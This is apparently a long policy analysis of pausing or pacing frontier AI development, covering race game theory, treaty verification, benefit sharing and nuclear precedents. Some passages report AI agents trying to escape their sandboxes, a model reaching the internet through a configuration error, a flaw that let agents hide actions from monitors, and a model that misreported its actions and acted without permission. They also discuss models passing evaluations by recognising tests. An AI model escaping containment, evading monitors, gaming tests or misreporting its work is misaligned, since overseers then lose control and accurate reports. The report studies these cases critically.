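In September, while OpenAI had training suspended, teams of its agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The halt therefore gave OpenAI time for safety work that used its strongest models. But the August restrictions seem to have delayed some safety experiments too, since OpenAI prioritized safety work when it moved experiments to more secure systems. A rule that exempted such experiments would avoid much of this delay, although a dangerous model might escape during one.

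### Building the brakes

Carlsmith's idea of "building the brakes" fits well with Shulman's advice, because governments can prepare now and decide later whether to halt. Within a single country, Carlsmith wants much more than preparation. If a failed safety case could mean everyone's death, he thinks a company should have to produce one at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He also thinks the law should forbid the company to continue until a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear standards.

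He also wants any system of restraint to include a route to approval, or "greenlighting". He expects a decades-long halt to be hard to sustain, because governments change and limits on algorithmic research are hard to verify. He thinks the time gained should go to safety research on real AI systems, including research done by AI, and that the checks should apply again at each new level of capability. He thinks governments are less likely to adopt a plan that offers no way to resume development. But he accepts that a complete halt could be worthwhile if further progress were extremely dangerous and subtler approaches proved too complicated.

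Carlsmith would let the standards change if unapproved projects were catching up. That may be sensible when a reckless rival would otherwise finish first, but it also gives every developer an incentive to exaggerate what its rivals are doing.

The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central system inside OpenAI that has to approve each request before a model can respond. Once a person or a monitoring model triggers a stop, output ends within 35 seconds. If the system fails, requests stop until it works again, a rule that OpenAI applied first to its most advanced research. The system is an improvement, but OpenAI took days to notice the Hugging Face attack, and detecting a problem is still likely to take longer than stopping the model.

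### What companies did when safety became costly

METR introduced the idea of company safety policies with such conditions in 2023, and later counted twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic's policy originally promised to pause development and deployment whenever its safeguards fell short of its own standards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise for cases where it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The promise would have mattered most in those cases, because a company with a large lead can pause without falling behind.

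Even so, both companies stopped some work later that year. Anthropic announced in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI, which had already paused in the summer, did so again in September after a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology site. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

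OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe enough to resume training. It restarted on 1 October after cutting the models off from the internet. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

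The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test stopping a release. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead without permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe, according to the report. OpenAI gave up a product launch, which is good evidence that it takes such results seriously. But Altman called the decision normal and said the model would not have been good for users. Few customers want an assistant that misreports its own work, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a dangerous model were also a very good product.

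On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case as a goal to work towards, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Several senior managers would review the documents, and any one of them could veto the training, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. In a more direct response to the summer's incidents, developers would also keep records that agents can't alter and limit how often a model may recognise that it is in a test, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

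OpenAI adopted much of this quickly. By 18 November it required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and another before public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Every research task in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case. However, the managers who hold the vetoes work for a company that loses money when they use them.

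### Amodei's proposals and the outside evaluators

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a partial remedy in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation among countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for its rivals and promised them the same access as employees. Altman promised to match that commitment.

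On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups can examine unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, and METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is far more than outsiders could see before, but less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Head Topics's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

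The terms of publication are fairly strong. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Publication could embarrass OpenAI into stopping a training run, but the announced terms don't give the evaluators the power to stop one themselves.

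Companies have made less progress on coordination. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a joint standards body by early 2027. Around the start of December, Amodei published proposals for laws on the pace of frontier development, and within hours Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own plan. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety grew. They argue that even a system with the right goals could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

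If governments enforced such a limit, it would amount to a conditional ban on everything above it. OpenAI and the campaigners for a ban would then disagree mainly about where to set the limit and what evidence would justify raising it. But OpenAI's plan doesn't settle who would enforce the limits.

The proposed measure of capability is also weak. OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

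### Moving thresholds and missed dangers

Critics of if-then commitments expect companies to move the thresholds whenever they become inconvenient. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment that a cautious person might have written in 2020, to stop if AI appears to deceive people, escapes from containment in a simple experiment or begins to act as an agent. AI systems have since done all of these things, and development continues. The essay proposes that developers now take the precautions they would have promised then.

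This criticism is partly unfair, because anyone choosing triggers in hindsight can pick ones that AI has already met. People may also learn that an early sign was less dangerous than it seemed, as biologists did with recombinant DNA. A better test of good faith is whether a company relaxes a rule because it has learned that the danger is smaller or because the rule has become a commercial disadvantage. Anthropic's change in February fails that test, since a competitor's progress doesn't make Anthropic's models safer.

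OpenAI's case is harder to judge. Its 2024 rules allowed it to continue developing a model only if the model scored "high" or below once safeguards were in place, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Whether Astra would have passed depends on how much its safeguards lowered the score, which OpenAI assigns itself.

A law could prevent a company from relaxing its own rules under commercial pressure. In September, Lehane (2026) said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national safety rules based on capability. California and the European Union already have laws that regulate the most serious risks from frontier models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with both laws, but it applies mainly to released models. It covers internal models, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack,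 only in some cases. A law meant to enforce the thresholds would therefore need to cover training and internal use, and give someone outside the company the power to stop them.

Giving the tests legal force would not help if they missed the danger. Suppose each of five tests catches a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time. If the tests make unrelated errors, the model has only a 0.03 per cent chance of passing all five. But if it passes one test by recognising that it is being tested, it may pass the others the same way, and its chance of passing all five could be as high as 20 per cent. Adding more tests of the same kind would then achieve little. Goodfire's part of the OpenAI assessment may be valuable because its researchers will examine what happens inside the models during training, which might reveal a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

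## How rivalry between states moves the threshold

Carl Shulman, who would save a pause for later, also thinks governments need far more conviction to halt AI development alongside a foreign rival than to restrain their own companies. The American and Chinese governments can each stop companies at home from recklessly building AI that might overthrow the government. If one does, all its companies stop together and none gains on the others. But no authority can stop both countries at once, so a government that halts has to worry about what the other will do.

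### Halting alone

Shulman objects to a halt by the leading country alone mainly because it narrows that country's lead. When two countries are close together, neither has much time for safety work. If the United States is a year ahead and halts for nine months while China continues, its lead shrinks to three months. That leaves only three months for safety work later, when the danger may be greater. Shulman compares a unilateral halt to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons while Russia and China keep theirs. He favours smaller reductions that show good faith and leave a deterrent.

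Carlsmith calls using up a lead in this way "burning a lead", and distinguishes it from "dropping out of the race", when a developer stops even though others will overtake it. A country that drops out can still publish safety research, but the countries still racing keep creating the danger.

One critic gave Shulman three scenarios in which a lone halt would not tighten the race. The rival might pull so far ahead that it had more time for safety than anyone had before. It might feel less pressure to hurry and halt as well. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling in its chips. Shulman partly accepted the point about copying, but he expected the gap to close anyway and most of the slowdown to come early, when it would matter less. He thought the other two outcomes were possible but less likely. If losing the leader's models to copy cut China's pace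 by a third, the nine-month halt in the example would shrink the US lead by six months instead of nine.

The critic also suggested imagining that China credibly halted alone, and asking how many of the benefits of that halt would also follow if the United States halted. The comparison is useful, but the two cases differ because a halt by the country that is behind widens the gap and gives the leader more time, while a halt by the leader does the opposite.

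The campaign group PauseAI says on its website that individual countries should halt now. The head of its American branch defended this on moral grounds, arguing that nobody should advance dangerous AI, whatever others do, even though a halt by everyone would be better. She also thought an American halt would slow other countries by depriving them of research to copy. Shulman replied that campaigners should ask for an international agreement and be wary of smaller demands that would make things much worse if the agreement never came. The moral argument is stronger for an engineer deciding where to work than for a government, which also has to protect its citizens from what other countries build.

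### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Carlsmith thinks the AI race, which people often describe as a prisoner's dilemma, may be closer to a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if both kept it. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone, so each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will help and to chase a hare if not. Both sides in such a game can keep an agreement without enforcement, as long as each expects the other to keep it.

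In his example, the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first in a rush, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, you have reason to rush too, because your system is slightly safer and you would rather win. If the rival waits, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 per cent, and winning may not be worth that.

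Carlsmith doesn't say how much a country values each world in which humanity survives, but those values determine which game it is playing. The next table adds invented values, with extinction worth 0 and a world led by your own country worth 100. If both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

| Value of a rival-led world and a shared one | Your choice | Result if the rival waits | Result if the rival rushes |
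|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 80 | Wait | 72 | 24 |
| 60 and 80 | Rush | 50 | 37 |
| 0 and 50 | Wait | 45 | 0 |
| 0 and 50 | Rush | 50 | 25 |

If a rival-led world is worth 60 and a shared world 80, a country's best choice is to do whatever its rival does, as in a stag hunt. If those values are 0 and 50, each country does better by rushing whether or not its rival waits, even though both would prefer that both waited, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If a shared world is always worth the average of a rival-led world and one the country leads itself, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the value of a rival-led world falls to about 11. At these levels of risk, a government therefore has reason to break a mutual halt only if it considers defeat almost as bad as extinction.

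The race could be easier to stop than it would be in a stag hunt. If two rushed projects can fail independently, a second one adds to the danger, and a country might do best to wait even while its rival rushes. The race could also be harder to stop because, as Carlsmith points out, a government that doesn't believe in the danger will rush whatever others do and won't want an agreement. Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling, because a country that assumes its rival will race has reason to race too. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes and disputes a 2024 passage in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful".

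### How bad a catastrophe must be for a halt to hold

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when a halt would serve a state's own interests. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of the seven authors, including Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. But they publish their formulas in full, so anyone can check the results.

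In their model, two states each decide once whether to race or pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if anyone loses control. The other quantities are:

- W, the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (a safe defeat is as good as victory) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- C, the cost of a catastrophe compared with the value of winning.
- s, the chance that a racing state avoids catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses and wins always avoids it.
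- σ, the uncertainty about the race. The higher it is, the less a faster state can count on winning.
- B = (1 − s)/σ, the boost a state gets from racing while its rival pauses.

Two equally capable states will both keep to a mutual halt if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B)) / (2(1 − s)) − 1.

A state does better to halt even while its rival races if

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1) / (2(1 − s)) − 1.

Roussel and colleagues mostly assume a 15 per cent risk from racing, so s is 0.85. This figure is their judgement after looking at surveys of AI researchers. The figures in the table, and the others below that use their formulas, are this report's calculations.

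| Assumptions | Lowest C at which a mutual halt holds | Lowest C at which a lone halt pays |
|---|---|---|
| 15% risk, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, but W = 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| The same, but σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The same, but a 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| The same, but a 30% risk | 0.6 | 21.3 |

In the top row, breaking a mutual halt raises a state's chance of winning safely by 19.5 percentage points, from 50 to 69.5 per cent, but creates a 12.3 per cent chance of catastrophe. Breaking the halt therefore leaves the state worse off if a catastrophe is more than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. A state that halts alone reduces the risk much less than one that keeps a mutual halt, because its rival will probably win and take the risk anyway. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 15 to 12.3 per cent, while the state's own chance of a safe victory drops from 42.5 to 18.2 per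 cent.

If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt, because each will halt if the other halts and race if the other races. Below 1.6 both race, and above 8.9 both halt even without an agreement.

Halving the winner's advantage lowers both thresholds, because a state that loses safely then keeps half the value of winning. A guaranteed share of the benefits could do this. For a mutual halt to hold, the drop in value from a safe defeat to a catastrophe must still be at least 1.6 times the drop from victory to a safe defeat.

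In the last two rows, more risk makes a mutual halt easier to justify but a lone halt much harder, because Roussel and colleagues assume that a state gains speed by accepting more risk. A rival willing to take a 30 per cent risk is so fast that a state halting alone has less than a 5 per cent chance of winning. If evidence showed that racing was more dangerous than people had thought but no faster, both thresholds would fall. Doubling the risk to 30 per cent while keeping the speed boost at its level in the top row lowers them to 0.3 and 3.1.

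The same calculation gives a risk threshold like those in earlier sections. Suppose a catastrophe is ten times as bad as victory is good, so C is 10, and the boost again stays fixed. A mutual halt then holds if the risk from racing is above 3.5 per cent, but halting alone is worthwhile only if the risk is above 13.7 per cent. Someone who starts at 1 per cent would need evidence of about 4 to 1 to support a mutual halt and 16 to 1 to support halting alone. With no rival, any risk would justify a halt, because waiting has no downside in this model. These figures support Shulman's claim about conviction, though their size depends on the assumptions.

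A lead makes an agreement harder in one respect, because the state behind has more to gain from cheating. Suppose one state would win 73 per cent of the time if both behaved the same way, with the other assumptions as in the top row. The leader would keep a mutual halt if C were above 0.4, and would halt alone if C were above 4.3. The state behind would keep a mutual halt only if C were above 2.8. Shulman is therefore right that a lead makes it easier for the leader to halt, but it also makes the other side less likely to keep a treaty. With a larger lead, the leader may halt while its rival races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

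### What the model leaves out

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real states do not make one decision and then wait for the result. A state might halt, then resume when further safety work seemed less valuable than getting ahead of its rival. More than two countries might join the race, which would probably make a halt less stable. Leaders also face elections, and may prefer a policy that helps them this year to one that serves the country over decades.

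The model also assumes that both states agree on the danger. A government that put the risk from racing at 1 per cent, but expected the same boost, would keep to a mutual halt only if C were at least 38. An agreement therefore depends on the more sceptical government, and evidence that persuades only Washington or only Beijing may achieve little.

States in the model can race or pause, but they can't continue development carefully. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding this option would create a "Goldilocks-zone" in which careful development was the best choice. Supporters of controlled development would say this is the option that matters. Without it, the model can show that a halt is better than a reckless race, but not that a halt is better than controlled development.

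A halt is also unrealistically good in this model because it removes the whole risk, postpones no medical benefits, and still lets one of the states win afterwards. If superintelligence built after a halt carried a 5 per cent risk and racing gave the same boost as before, the threshold for a mutual halt would rise from 1.6 to 2.7. The model doesn't cover relinquishment, since nobody would then win.

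Roussel and colleagues think a halt is becoming more plausible because governments take the danger more seriously. They cite opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, new government institutes for AI safety, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. These are weak evidence that any government would accept defeat to avoid a catastrophe, because signing a declaration and opening an institute require little sacrifice.

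### Other models of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use a simpler model. They work at RAND, an American research organisation, and study AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Two countries choose between careful and fast development. Let G be how much more the first to succeed gets than the second, x the chance that a careful country beats a fast one, and c the expected cost to both if either goes fast. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

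(0.5 − x)G > c.

If c is larger than that, they are in a game like the stag hunt. With the odds from the top row of the table, x is about 18 per cent. If going fast carries a 15 per cent risk, the loss from a catastrophe must be about 2.1 times G for mutual restraint to hold, fairly close to the 1.6 from the other model.

The two models differ on whether it helps for one country to halt alone. In the RAND model, one fast country creates the whole danger, so a careful country loses ground without making anyone safer, and halting alone is never worthwhile, however bad the catastrophe would be. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the danger depends on who wins, so halting alone does some good. Abraham and colleagues accept that their RAND result could change if two fast countries were more dangerous than one.

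They also consider a race that lasts many rounds, in which ordinary AI products earn money until the breakthrough. Suppose the advantage from going fast exceeds its expected cost by 9. If the breakthrough has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds if careful development earns just over 1 more per round than going fast alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, it needs to earn more than 9 more. Countries can also threaten to race permanently if the other cheats, but that threat deters less when few rounds remain. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain as the breakthrough gets closer, which is a reason to negotiate early, even for people who agree with Shulman that the halt should come late.

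Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also give states reason not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states act rationally to survive, then a state that expected its rival to gain that advantage might go to war to prevent it. They add that a race would make loss of control more likely and could undermine liberal democracy at home. They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt, and should cooperate.

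This is a good reply to people who count a decisive advantage only as a benefit. But the same assumption makes a secret violation more frightening, because the cheater could dominate everyone else. It strengthens the case for an agreement and means the agreement needs stricter verification. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, similarly finds that cooperation could become possible once the model includes existential risks that build up over time.

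### Checking a halt and checking managed development

A stag hunt ends well only if each side believes the other will cooperate, so an agreement needs a way to check that both sides are complying. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research lists three things that would help: knowing where AI chips are, how people use them, and what the resulting models can do. An agreement that permits more kinds of work generally requires inspectors to know more.

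| Agreement | What inspectors must learn about the chips | What they must learn about the models |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown of all large AI data centres | Where they are and whether they are off | Nothing |
| Halt on new training, with existing models still in use | Where they are and whether they are training a model or only running one | Whether each is on the permitted list |
| Managed development | Where they are and how developers train each model | Whether each is safe enough for the next step |

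A complete shutdown is the easiest option to check, because inspectors can cut the power and seal the buildings. But MIRI's draft treaty and most other proposals for a ban would let people keep using existing models, and the chips that run a model can often train one too. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that satellites can show roughly how large a data centre is but not what it is calculating. Most proposed bans would therefore need many of the same verification tools as managed development.

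Managed development remains harder to verify than a halt because inspectors must also judge whether each new model is safe, even if the model can recognise their tests. Under a halt, nobody has to make that judgement until someone wants to resume development.

Harack and colleagues think states could not reliably verify rules on data centre computing today, but could after a few years of serious work. They suggest a method that would protect each country's secrets. Equipment in a data centre would record the work and produce "cryptographic commitments", short codes that would expose any later change to the data without revealing the data themselves. The country would later send the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both sides had inspected. Computers there would check the data against the codes, test whether the work had followed the rules, and report only the result to the other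 country.

Some leading chips already have the necessary features, and engineers might build separate monitoring equipment within months. But Harack and colleagues know of no system that does all of this, and no civilian AI data centre that could withstand a serious attack by a capable state. Their method also can't fully check an AI system that uses outside tools such as the internet, as many agents do.

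*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification for large-scale AI, so that states don't have to rely on one method. Harack's *AI Verification* (2026) and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* both argue that such tools could let rivals make credible promises without exposing their secrets or having to trust each other. That is plausible for data centres both sides know about, but hidden ones pose a separate problem.

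### Hidden chips and undetected cheating

A country can easily show that it has a certain AI system by demonstrating it, but it can't show that it has no secret project. Harack and colleagues suggest reducing this uncertainty by counting chips, since the more chips inspectors can account for, the smaller any secret project must be.

Inspectors would need a very accurate count of AI chips to enforce a low limit. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, and inspectors account for 99.9 per cent of them. If one country had hidden the other 10,000 and used them together, it could pass the limit of 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft in just over a day. It would need about three years to reach 10^27, the cap Aguirre proposes. A higher limit is therefore much easier to enforce.

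A country that cheats also has different opportunities under a halt than under managed development. Under a halt, its secret project only has to overtake the models that existed when the halt began, and it can spend years doing so. Under managed development, the project has to overtake legal projects that are still improving, but the country already has trained staff and working data centres, so it could openly abandon the agreement and race ahead within days.

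Fear of secret cheating raises the threshold for a mutual halt, but only slightly when suspicion is low. In the top row of the earlier table, a state keeps to a mutual halt if C is at least 1.6. If it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is secretly racing, the threshold rises to 1.8. At 50 per cent it is 2.9, and if the state is certain its rival is cheating, it is 8.9, the same as for halting alone. Imperfect verification can still make a halt worthwhile, but it has to keep suspicion fairly low.

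Detection also discourages a state from cheating. The figure of 1.6 assumes that the rival never notices the cheating and stays halted. If the rival had an even chance of discovering it, and could then resume racing before the cheater gained a head start, the threshold would fall to 0.4. With slower detection it would fall less, because the cheater would keep some of its lead.

States have accepted weak verification when they thought a secret violation would do them little harm. Harack and colleagues say this is partly why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, whereas states spent decades solving verification before they agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that believed superintelligence would give a rival decisive power would probably demand at least as much certainty as states did for chemical weapons.

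Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, therefore want governments to build an "Off Switch" first, much like the "brakes" that Carlsmith proposes. They also discuss countries restraining each other by threatening to sabotage advanced projects. That would require less cooperation, but each country would still have to see what its rivals were doing, and Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high. Their preferred plan has a long lead time. Harack and colleagues expect full verification of rules on AI development to take at least a year of serious preparation, and perhaps several, so governments that start preparing only once the evidence justifies a halt may be unable to verify one when they need it.

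## Sharing benefits among states

Verification can assure a government that its rivals are also keeping an agreement, but the government still gives something up by keeping it, and a share of the benefits of AI can compensate for that. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, gives three reasons for sharing benefits: to help poorer countries grow, to make them less dependent on foreign technology, and to win cooperation from other states.

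Sharing benefits could win cooperation in two ways. It gives a rival less reason to race, as the calculation with a smaller winner's advantage showed. It also gives states outside the race a reason to turn away developers seeking looser rules, if those states get something valuable for enforcing the rules.

Money can compensate a state for lost income but not for lost security. If the Chinese government feared that an American superintelligence could disarm it, a tenth of the profits would do little to reassure it. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States might share some benefits with competitors to assure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. But they expect this to be harder politically than helping poor countries, the aim of most sharing proposals.

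A state also has little reason to cooperate in exchange for benefits it would get anyway. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's free Llama 2 models, and prices for using leading models have fallen quickly. As AI spreads through the market, a government can ask for less in return for sharing it.

### What states can share

The simplest benefit to share is access to finished models. A developer can offer an app, let foreign companies connect their software to a model on its servers, or publish the model's weights, the numbers that define it, for anyone to download. Somebody has to pay for the computing. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, so a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less there, and governments could subsidise the price. Government support has been small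 so far. The US Export-Import Bank approved nearly $8 million to help foreign buyers pay for American AI between January 2020 and September 2023.

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but nobody can recall published weights. That control also means that a country that runs its hospitals on a foreign model could lose access overnight. This risk is smaller when the provider also gains from sharing. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on satellite positions because a collision would harm everyone. It might share AI that detects epidemics for the same reason.

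Computing power is riskier to share because people can use it to train new models. States could build a shared supply, much as European countries pooled money for the physics laboratory CERN. Alternatively, donors and cloud companies could pay for time in existing data centres. A cloud company can check roughly what its customers are running, but chips that a country owns would need built-in controls, which still require a lot of research. Computing power is also of limited use without engineers, and reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India stayed there in 2022. Dennis and colleagues warn that moving chips away from the leading companies could slow progress, though supporters of a pause might welcome that.

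Income is the most flexible benefit. Companies could donate part of their profits, governments could tax them and spend more on foreign aid, or an international fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends. None of this transfers dangerous technology directly, although a government could spend the money on chips. The obstacle is political. The UN has long had a target for rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, but only five of 31 met it in 2023.

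States can also share decisions, for example by giving other countries a vote on safety standards or on whether a more capable model may go ahead. The leading state then gives up control instead of money. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) argues that the countries due to receive benefits should help design the whole agreement from the start. These countries could vote on general rules without learning how to build a model, but to judge whether a particular model is safe, they might need information that would help them copy it.

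### The Baruch Plan

States have tried to exchange benefits for restraint before, with nuclear technology. In March 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would own all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb or a reactor. According to a history by Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, the report described inspections and policing as poor methods of control. By owning the material, the authority could both prevent bomb-making and promote peaceful uses.

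Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations, added the enforcement that the report had deliberately avoided. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he proposed penalties for violations such as illegally owning an atomic bomb, and wanted a majority vote to settle such cases so that no country could veto its own punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and refused to give up its veto. It abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December 1946, and the US Department of Energy considers the plan to have been dead by early 1947.

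Each government had reason to object to the other's order of steps. The Americans would have given up their advantage before they could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs and could change their minds. But a better order might not have saved the plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet negotiator, was certain forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American ones either.

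Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) draws lessons from these years for other dangerous technologies. It finds that radical plans for international control can attract broad support, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, 2023). Declarations in favour of AI safety may therefore be weak evidence that states would accept a treaty.

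The Baruch Plan was a poor test of whether sharing benefits can persuade states to hold back, because nuclear power stations were still years away and the international authority it proposed had little to offer. It is better evidence that a leader gives its rivals a reason to keep going when it asks them to stop first and promises to share later. An American offer to share superintelligence once China had halted would have the same flaw.

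The Soviet Union made a more modest proposal in 1947, which the negotiators turned down. A scientific adviser to the French delegation later recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that the proposal was very similar to the treaty adopted two decades later.

### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the time President Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations in December 1953, the Soviet Union and Britain also had bombs. The United States now offered other states help with peaceful uses of nuclear energy, rather than asking them to hand all their nuclear work to an international owner. Over the following years it supplied research reactors and trained foreign scientists. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and check that states did not divert it to weapons.

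India used this kind of help to make a bomb. In the 1950s Canada provided a research reactor and the United States supplied its heavy water. India promised to use both peacefully, but the agreements did not provide for IAEA inspections of the reactor. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel and set off a nuclear device in May 1974, calling the test a peaceful explosion. In response, the exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of equipment that could help a weapons programme.

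India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and set stricter terms. Five states that already had nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being, while the other members promised never to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to help with it if they can. Article VI requires all members to negotiate on disarmament in good faith.

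Almost every country has joined the NPT, and nine now have nuclear weapons, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 there could be by the 1970s. But access to reactors was probably not the main reason so few countries have built them. West Germany and Japan relied on American military protection, and the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to stop developing weapons. Many other members never wanted a bomb. Political scientists still disagree about whether help with civilian nuclear power makes weapons programmes more likely.

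A 1994 agreement with North Korea is a more direct test of payment for restraint. North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The reactors fell years behind schedule, and in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. The agreement collapsed, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. Even so, the plutonium freeze lasted about eight years. A delay that long in AI development would be very valuable if researchers could use it to make AI safer.

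Offering states benefits for giving up nuclear weapons seems to work best when they want nuclear technology more than the weapons. It has done less to restrain governments that thought a bomb was essential to their survival. India's nuclear test also shows that inspectors need to verify promises of peaceful use.

AI is harder to share safely than nuclear power. Scher points out that a nuclear weapon has a plainly dangerous purpose, whereas an AI system becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. States can supply a reactor without supplying a bomb, and inspectors can check that the fuel isn't diverted to weapons. But the AI system best at designing medicines might also be among the best at designing a pathogen.

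### Proposals for AI

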